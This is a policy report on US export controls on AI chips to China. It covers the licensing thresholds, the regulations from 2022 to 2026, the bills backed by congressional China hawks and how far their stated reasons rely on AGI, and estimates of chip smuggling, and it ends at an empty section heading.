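# China hawks in Congress and the military case for AI chip export controls

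## AI chips, export licenses and the lawmakers who want tighter rules

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips to China. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. The restriction is an export control, which requires a company to get a government license before sending a product to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The Biden and Trump administrations have both revised the rules several times, and a bipartisan group in Congress wants to write stricter limits into law. Many of its members are China hawks, who treat China as a strategic adversary and favor strong measures to limit its power. On December 6, 2026, three chip bills were close to being included in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill to which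 Congress often attaches other measures.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. To train one, engineers run huge amounts of text or images through it, repeatedly measuring how far its output is from the target and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Running a finished model doesn't change the weights, but each word of an answer requires another pass through them. Both training and running a model consist mainly of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, trillions of times. An AI chip can do thousands of these steps at once, far more than an ordinary processor.

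A chip's usefulness for AI depends on more than raw speed. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so the links between them must be fast. Running a model depends more on memory, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly. A chip can therefore be mediocre for training and still good for running models. The standard example is Nvidia's H20, a version designed for China. It has fewer processing cores than the H100 it derives from but keeps very fast memory, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

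American designs dominate this market partly for historical reasons. Nvidia first made chips for computer games. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used them to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognize the contents of photographs, and the company then moved its investment toward AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Developers have since written much of the field's software for Nvidia hardware, which makes switching difficult. AMD, another American firm, sells competing chips. Manufacturing also limits competition, since only a few companies can make such chips and the specialized high-bandwidth memory they need is in short supply. Huawei and other Chinese firms design AI chips too, but some experts regard that memory as a chokepoint for them, the Congressional Research Service noted.

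### How a license works, and which chips need one

The legal basis for chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the President to restrict exports that could add substantially to another country's military strength. It covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. An exporter looks up its product on the Commerce Control List, checks whether the destination, buyer or use triggers a license requirement, and if so applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies.

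Whether BIS grants a license depends largely on the review policy it has announced for the product. Under a "presumption of denial," applicants can expect a refusal, which some lawyers describe as an effective ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under "case-by-case" review, the outcome is open. Switching from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can therefore reopen a market without removing the license requirement. US jurisdiction also extends to many goods made abroad, because they contain enough American content or were made with American technology or equipment. Nvidia's chips, for example, need licenses even though they are made in Taiwan.

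BIS can also restrict particular buyers, by putting them on its Entity List. For AI chips, though, the main test is technical. The relevant category on the control list is 3A090, and the text that BIS adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rests on two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

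MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so in practice TPP is the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's result differs by bit length, the highest one counts. Nvidia's specifications for the H200 imply about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, excluding a shortcut that skips zeros, which BIS also disregards, so its TPP is about 15,800.

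The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuitry in square millimeters. The 2023 thresholds combine the two measures.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

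Density matters because, under a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could order more, smaller chips and wire them together. A chip with a TPP of 1,800 on 300 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 6.0, so paragraph a.2 covers it. If the same chip were spread over 800 square millimeters, its density would be 2.25 and it would fall outside the category. Most gaming hardware is exempt because the rule excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

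Both numbers describe a single chip. Aggregate compute, the total AI computing capacity available to a country, also depends on how many chips its companies can buy, rent or smuggle.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on October 7, 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it justified them by citing China's defense modernization and its policy of military-civil fusion, which makes civilian technology, firms and universities available to the armed forces. A year later, BIS warned that advanced chips and supercomputers help to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of all of these.

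The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia released the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS introduced the thresholds in the table above, which also covered those two chips, and Nvidia then brought out the H20. The same revision required licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers and capped the total computing power that could go to most of them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

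In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell the H20 in China. By August the administration had reversed course and approved sales, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump announced a larger opening: Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a 25% payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions are detailed:

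- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers.
- The computing power it ships to China in a given product may not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.
- The chips may not be for a military end use or a military end user, and no such user may have remote access to them.

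The ban on military use is the condition most relevant to the case for controls, and the hardest to check. The exporter relies largely on what its Chinese customer reports. BIS promises to confirm the certifications, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the bureau has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China, and that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between civilian and military organizations. Allowing these sales has had little commercial effect so far. Nvidia has said that the licenses granted in May 2026 drew little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

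Two further steps in 2026 dealt with Chinese companies outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in another country, such as Malaysia. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. After BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied.

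The guidance did not settle whether Chinese companies could rent chips. A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use one over the internet, in somebody else's data center. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts such access. As the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or roughly 760 H200s. Sites that operate as a linked whole count together, and data centers that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion (the movement of a legally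 exported chip to a user or place that the license does not allow).

The executive branch adopted all of these measures and can undo them just as quickly. Its quick reversal on the H20 helps explain why lawmakers who favor controls want a statute.

### The Select Committee and the committees that advance bills

The most visible of these lawmakers sit on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee). The House created the committee in January 2023 and re-established it in 2025. The resolution that created it limits it to investigating and making policy recommendations, so it may not act on any bill.

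The House Select Committee on the CCP can gather evidence and apply pressure. Its *Rules of the Select Committee* provide for hearings, reports and subpoenas, and its members write many letters. Its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about chip controls in December 2024, and the committee published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025. At a hearing on April 16, 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged Congress to maintain the controls and close the loopholes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Moolenaar also comments on each change in the rules. In a statement the committee published on June 2, 2026, he praised the administration for closing a "loophole" with its guidance on Chinese companies abroad, although BIS had presented the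 guidance as a restatement of its 2023 requirement.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was the ranking member (the minority party's senior member) from the committee's first Congress until January 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he was running for the Senate. His successor, Ro Khanna, represents part of Silicon Valley and has a somewhat different emphasis. In September 2026, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP announced that Khanna would hold a virtual hearing calling for an agreement between the United States and China to pace AI development and address shared risks such as loss of control.

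Bills on export controls go through the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, and some of the main sponsors sit on them.

- Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Chip Security Act, which concerns checks on where exported chips are. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the effort in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026.
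- Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, back the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones.
- Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs Foreign Affairs, introduced a bill to give Congress a say over licenses for advanced chips.

Committee approval often doesn't lead to a floor vote, so the sponsors have turned to the NDAA. Roll Call reported that Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to put Cotton's bill into a large package of NDAA amendments. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google have lobbied to keep the bill out.

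### AGI, timelines and the case without them

Among people who work on AI, a common argument for chip controls concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. People with short "timelines", who expect AGI within a few years, argue that if it gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first, then each shipment of chips to China affects who that will be, and even a brief delay on the Chinese side is valuable.

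The same argument is much weaker if AGI is a long way off. Over twenty years, China may well replace foreign chips and chipmaking tools with its own (indigenization), and controls may speed that up by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a home market. People who doubt that AGI will ever arrive have no reason to accept the argument at all.

Official terminology doesn't help keep the arguments separate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", but the hardware is the same category 3A090 as before, and the announcement contains no forecast about AGI.

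A timeline-free case for chip controls is one that does not depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives. The reasons BIS gave in 2022 and 2023 fit this description, since weapons design and mass surveillance do not require AGI. Such an argument can still be weak. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, might need so few chips that no realistic limit would leave it short, or it might do its most important work on processors that the controls do not cover. The controls also reduce chip sales and push China to develop its own chips, and their benefits would have to outweigh these drawbacks without any help from a future breakthrough. This needs to be tested separately for each way that AI chips are said to strengthen the Chinese state.

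## The reasons the lawmakers give, and how often AGI is among them

In their bills, press releases and committee speeches, the lawmakers who want tighter chip controls most often cite American leadership in AI, a phrase that may or may not include AGI. They mention the Chinese military often in speeches but much less in bills, and they hardly mention supercomputing at all. This record only partly supports the common description of them as worried about the Chinese military, state surveillance and supercomputing.

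### What the bills contain

Two of the main bills open with a "sense of Congress," a statement of opinion that creates no legal duty but lets sponsors explain their reasons. The one in the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Cotton introduced, begins with the hope that American technology will be the foundation of AI worldwide and that supplying allies with computing power will earn goodwill. It then cites the need to protect exported chips from diversion and theft, for the sake of competitiveness and national security. The last point is that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. The words "China" and "military" do not appear in the bill.

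The clause in the GAIN AI Act describes a chip shortage. Banks and Warren offered this version of the act as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, and it appears in the Congressional Record as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). According to the clause, demand for AI chips far exceeds supply, and Americans wait many months for the latest ones while sales to countries under a US arms embargo, or close to such countries, take up production capacity. Commerce should therefore restrict less advanced chips for as long as American buyers are waiting for them, and deny licenses for the most powerful chips, those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The shortage doesn't explain the flat denial, which would apply even if Nvidia could fill every American order. There must be another reason for it, and the mention of arms embargoes suggests a military one.

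Mast's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), has no statement of purpose, but its reasons are apparent from what the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress before approving a sale. The department would have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support the "military, intelligence, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities" of a country of concern, and explain how the license deals with military-civil fusion. None of the other three bills mentions surveillance. The department would also have to certify that the sale leaves enough chips for American customers and preserves the American advantage in total installed computing power. A separate assessment would cover US market share in AI models, cloud services and chips.

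Moolenaar's own bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026), has a seven-point statement of policy that doesn't mention the Chinese military. It calls for the United States to lead in spreading AI hardware and software, keep adversaries reliant on American and allied suppliers, and stop any adversary from accumulating nearly as much AI hardware as the United States has. One point favors "crowding out their domestic markets with United States AI hardware," an argument usually made by people who want to sell China more chips. Military uses and weapons of mass destruction come up only later, in a list of end uses that an exporter would have to rule out.

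### What the sponsors tell the public

The sponsors describe these bills rather differently from the bills' own text. On June 25, 2025, Moolenaar opened a hearing of the House Select Committee on China. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he linked DeepSeek to censorship, propaganda and military use, and called it a weapon for authoritarian control. He said this was why he had introduced the Chip Security Act. The Senate text of that act contains none of this.

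Senator Jim Banks made a similar switch. His *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025) presents the GAIN AI Act as a way to give American companies first access to chips and to "beat China" in AI. On Steve Bannon's podcast, he said that nothing was more "America First" than keeping chips from enemies who would use them against the United States, according to the New York Times article *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. Senator Tom Cotton kept closer to his bill in his *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025), where he spoke of expanding America's position in the global market while guarding its technological edge.

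The military argument was most prominent in December 2025, when Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) collects statements from seven members. Mast said he had seen adversaries use American technology to strengthen their armed forces, and wanted Congress to review chip sales the way it reviews arms sales. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, named military targeting, mass surveillance and cyber operations. Moolenaar mentioned China's "relentless military expansion" but also its "economic aggression."

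Moolenaar's emphasis has since varied with the bill. In January, he argued in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026) that American chips must not fuel China's military modernization or its surveillance state. In April, in the committee's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), he cited American dominance in AI and a level playing field for American business, and mentioned national security in general terms.

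Warren has also changed her reasons. When the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025, she welcomed it in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren* because American customers, including small businesses and startups, would no longer wait in line behind "China's tech giants." On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee about chips smuggled into China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said at the hearing that she had never met an American who thought the Chinese military should be free to use American AI against the United States. She added that this was true whatever people thought of AI regulation in general, which she also supports. The committee's chairman, the South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, spoke of national security throughout but never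 mentioned the Chinese military. He said "the race to control machine intelligence" would have a winner and was about more than market share.

The table shows which of six possible reasons appear in fourteen of these texts. "Stated" means the text presents the reason as a goal or a danger. "Condition" means the reason appears only in a test that a sale would have to pass. A general appeal to national security does not count as a reference to the Chinese military.

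| Text | Chinese military | Surveillance | Supercomputing or weapons design | Supply for US buyers | US leadership | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | – | – | – | – | stated | – |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | – | – | – | stated | stated | – |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, December 2025 | condition | condition | – | condition | condition | – |
| SCALE Act, April 2026 | condition | – | condition | condition | stated | – |
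| Cotton, May 2025 | – | – | – | – | stated | – |
| Moolenaar, June 2025 | stated | stated | – | – | stated | – |
| Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 | stated | stated | – | – | stated | stated |
| Banks, September 2025 | – | – | – | stated | stated | – |
| Warren, October 2025 | – | – | – | stated | stated | – |
| Mast, December 2025 | stated | – | – | – | stated | – |
| Moolenaar, January 2026 | stated | stated | – | – | stated | – |
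| Moolenaar, April 2026 | – | – | – | – | stated | – |
| Scott, December 2026 | – | – | – | – | stated | unclear |
| Warren, start of opening statement, December 2026 | stated | – | – | – | – | – |

Leadership appears in thirteen of the fourteen texts. The Chinese military appears in seven, counting five of the ten statements and the conditions of two bills. Surprisingly, supercomputing and weapons design appear only once, in the SCALE Act's condition about weapons of mass destruction. BIS emphasized supercomputers and weapons when it justified the controls, but the sponsors have largely dropped that argument. These texts are by sponsors and committee leaders, and a different selection would change the counts somewhat. For example, in the December 2025 collection, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, said that advanced chips play a pivotal role in weapon systems. Only a very different selection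 would move AGI from the bottom of the counts.

### Why the bills and the speeches differ

The most likely explanations are political, though these are inferences. A bill needs votes from lawmakers who disagree about a lot. A conservative Republican and a progressive Democrat backed the GAIN AI Act while a Republican administration was loosening the controls. They did not have to agree about Chinese military power to complain that American startups were waiting for chips. That complaint was enough to get the measure through the Senate. But the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare, and negotiators left it out of the compromise text.

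The AI OVERWATCH Act also faced opposition from David Sacks, the White House AI czar, before the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Republican sponsors therefore had good reason to present their bills as serving the president's goals. Moolenaar did so in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, saying a package of export control bills would support President Trump's "vision for American AI dominance."

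Committee jurisdiction probably matters as well. House Foreign Affairs oversees arms sales, so conditions about foreign militaries fit naturally in its bills. Mast modeled his bill on that oversight, including a 30-day period in which Congress could block a sale. Cotton's bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where competitiveness is a more common subject. But Scott opened that committee's December 2026 hearing by declaring that nothing mattered more than national security, so jurisdiction explains the text of members' bills better than it explains their public remarks.

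Cotton's clause about larger and faster shipments directly addresses an industry objection. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, has argued that tracking requirements could make American chip companies less competitive, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Practical concerns also matter in drafting, because an official can check where a chip is, or whether an American customer is waiting for one, far more easily than whether a sale will help modernize the PLA.

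A bill's text is weak evidence of what its sponsors care about most, because it reflects what they thought their colleagues would accept. Their speeches likewise reflect what they thought would persuade an audience. The sponsors didn't rely much on AGI in either.

### The hearing where AGI did come up

The main exception is the hearing of June 25, 2025, where four of the sixteen members who attended referred to AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by name. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, called it the most "AGI-serious" discussion in the history of Congress, in a post quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

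Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He told his colleagues that the army was a form of AGI and that China was making an all-out push to dominate that technology. He said he was "working on" an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to conform to human values and obey the laws that apply to people. That day he and Moolenaar instead introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

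His safety proposal covered both American and Chinese AI systems, and he did not connect it with chips. In his questions to the witnesses, he gave the usual reasons for export controls, saying that Chinese companies use American chips to modernize the military and facilitate human rights abuses. Nothing he said about exports depended on AGI.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, came closer to an AGI argument for controls. He asked how near China was to matching TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing them. He then said that the United States and China were racing toward superintelligence, and that whoever got there first would probably be the superpower of the century. Later he asked whether the 2022 controls had a fatal flaw, because China could still buy chips with high memory bandwidth. He spent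 most of his five minutes on electricity and did not explicitly connect these points.

The other members had different concerns. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world." Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, did not use the term "AGI," but he agreed with a witness that AI able to build its own successors would be a red line. A year later he co-sponsored a bill on the subject, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Like Krishnamoorthi's proposal, the bill addresses AI safety rather than exports.

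A witness made the AGI argument for chip controls in full. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the members that "powerful AI" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he compared such a system to a country of geniuses in a data center. He urged Congress to strengthen export controls because the competition "fundamentally runs on compute." Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, supported export controls at the same hearing but gave no timeline for powerful AI. He described a long contest over the coming years and decades and said its course was very hard to predict. He warned that controls would not be enough, since China would improve over time.

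### What "winning the AI race" means

Most of the lawmakers in the table refer to a race, a lead or an edge, but few say where the race ends. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, told the June 2025 hearing that the United States was in two races. The first was the old contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, with AI as a new tool. The second was a race toward superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time.

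The argument that even a brief delay is valuable applies only to the race to superintelligence, because only that race has a finish line. In great-power competition, a country can be ahead this year and behind in ten years, so "winning" only means staying ahead, and somebody has to show what each year of being ahead is worth.

The bills fit the idea of an open-ended contest better. The AI OVERWATCH Act refers to installed computing power and market share, and the SCALE Act would have Commerce reset its limits at least once a year, which suits a competition that nobody expects to end soon. The speeches are less clear. In June 2025 Moolenaar compared AI to both the space race, which had a definite goal in the Moon landing, and the Cold War, which lasted more than forty years. In June 2026 he told the public that "winning the AI race" required strictly enforced controls, but the statement from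 the House Select Committee on the CCP gives no indication of what would count as winning. Scott's opening statement supports both readings. "There will be a winner" suggests an end, while preserving American dominance "for generations to come" suggests a position to defend indefinitely. His "machine intelligence" may mean AGI or simply AI, so it is marked "unclear" in the table.

This vagueness about where the AI race ends helps hold a coalition together, but it weakens the argument. A speaker can make the race sound as urgent as a race to superintelligence while offering evidence only about smuggling or market share. Self avoided this problem in December 2025 when he said the AI race was "not a sci-fi story anymore" and then listed uses that exist today.

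Companies invoke the AI race to argue both for and against export controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI companies have used the phrase in newspaper advertisements, white papers and hearings to support export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Nvidia invokes the race to argue for selling more chips abroad.

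### Nvidia's "doomer" charge

Nvidia has also accused supporters of controls of relying on fantasies about AI. In the best-known example, on September 4, 2025, a company spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the AI Diffusion Rule was "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" (*'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill*, 2025). The comment came two days after the GAIN AI Act appeared in the Senate's draft defense bill. A "doomer" here is someone who fears that AI could destroy humanity.

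Nvidia had applied the phrase to the abandoned Diffusion Rule, although the headline attached it to the GAIN AI Act. The company added that the rule "should not be revived," implying that the new bill would revive it. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, from the think tank CSIS, drew the same connection without the insulting phrase. Nvidia's objection to the bill itself was commercial. According to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, the company said that it never deprived American customers, so the bill would restrict competition to solve "a problem that does not exist."

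The charge soon broadened. On September 9 The New York Times described a lobbying campaign that treated the Republican-sponsored rules as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers," which astonished Republicans who supported the rules. Huang was still warning policymakers against "science fiction" fears in July 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), though by then he was talking about AI policy in general.

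The charge is wrong about what the GAIN AI Act contains, since waiting times for chips are not science fiction, even if Nvidia disputes them. A more serious version of the charge is that the stated reasons are too weak to justify strict controls without a belief that AGI is imminent. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* makes this argument about critics of the decision to sell the H200, and concludes that without a clear path to superintelligence, the controls may not be worth their cost to American suppliers. The critics it discusses are former Biden officials such as Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, rather than the sponsors in Congress.

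There is some evidence that concern about AGI influenced the first controls. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general concern about AI misuse turned in 2021 and 2022 into a concern that China might misuse the technology or reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages." This is a critic's account of thinking inside the executive branch, and BIS published military reasons for the controls at the time. Defenders describe the aim differently. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply to one critic, called the controls a "speed bump" that helps maintain the American lead in AI and limit China's military capabilities.

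### Whose premises?

Groups that worry about AI risk support chip controls, which makes the suspicion easier to understand. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund backs the Chip Security Act. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Republican members of the Banking Committee and then Warren to argue for limits on chip sales to China. Warren said afterward that she and Amodei had also discussed AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, campaigned for the GAIN AI Act with American Compass, a conservative economic think tank.

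These groups use much the same public arguments as the sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's case for the Chip Security Act is about smuggling, privacy and the chance to export more chips to allies. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the Senate's passage of the GAIN AI Act a win for "economic competitiveness and national security," according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Some of the groups' staff may care more about AGI than these arguments suggest, and may have chosen arguments that work in Congress. Even if that is true, it would not tell us why Banks or Cotton wants the bill.

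People often support the same measure for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, American Compass and FDD Action, a group with hawkish views on foreign policy, all backed the AI OVERWATCH Act. FDD Action stressed China's military and intelligence services, while American Compass stressed the risk that companies might sell off an economic and security lead for short-term profit. These groups' reasons don't show why Mast, the bill's sponsor, supports it, and it would be arbitrary to pick one group's views and attribute them to him.

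A better test is whether an argument still holds without AGI. Warren's objection to arming the Chinese military does, as does the complaint about waiting times, but Torres's claim about the superpower of the century does not. The design of the bills is weaker evidence. The GAIN AI Act would allow exports of less advanced chips once American orders were filled, and someone who believed that every shipment could decide who reaches AGI first would be unlikely to agree to that. The two-year ban on sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the House committee added to the AI OVERWATCH Act, is more ambiguous. Two years could be decisive for someone who expects AGI by 2028, but the ban would also appeal to anyone who wants to keep a military rival a chip generation behind.

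Lawmakers may hold beliefs about AGI that they don't state publicly. Once Nvidia had made "doomer" an insult, a Republican who argued from AGI would have helped the company, so silence about AGI after September 2025 is weaker evidence of what lawmakers believe than its absence from the Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced that May. But a belief that sponsors keep to themselves doesn't support the argument they make to their colleagues. Their case holds regardless of what they privately expect of AGI if American chips strengthen China's armed forces as much as Mast and Warren suggest. If the military benefit is small, they need another reason, and most of them have not offered AGI as one.

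## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

A limit on chip sales to China only works if exported chips stay with authorized buyers. US prosecutors allege that smugglers have sent billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware to China through companies in other countries. The Chip Security Act would make exporters check for such smuggling, but it would not change which chips China may buy.

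### How the chips get there

Nvidia sells many of its chips to manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers for data centers. Smuggling usually starts with a company outside China that orders servers as if for its own data center, then passes them to brokers who ship them to China. Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling the chips once they arrive, so dealers can advertise them. In 2024 New York Times reporters found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell banned chips, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. One vendor told the reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

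The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, an American company. Prosecutors allege that several of its employees sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that had no room for so many, and that most of the servers then went to China through brokers. Prosecutors specify arrivals only for April and May 2025, when servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China. The defendants include a Supermicro co-founder, and the indictment came a week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the Chip Security Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In one case, defendants allegedly tried to fool inspectors by setting up dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

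### How many chips

Published totals for smuggled chips are modeled estimates, because nobody has counted the chips. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would account for about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, but the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

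Epoch AI's estimate covers a longer period and measures chips in "H100-equivalents," so that a newer chip counts for more than an older one. Epoch estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch combined the results of two methods to get these figures.

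- **Diversion.** Epoch added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, though the true share could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%. It also made deductions for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have arrived. The median was about 530,000.
- **Resale.** Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was about 700,000.

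The two results roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both depend heavily on guesses about activity that nobody has observed. Epoch took its detection rate partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed also account for almost nine-tenths of the list of cases, and without Megaspeed it would fall to about 171,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at a similar cumulative figure, 452,000, but started from the CNAS estimate, so this isn't independent confirmation.

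Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but the $3.2 billion gap is what one would expect if exporters were hiding where the servers went. Large-scale smuggling is therefore hard to dispute, though estimates of its size differ by a factor of five or more.

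### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

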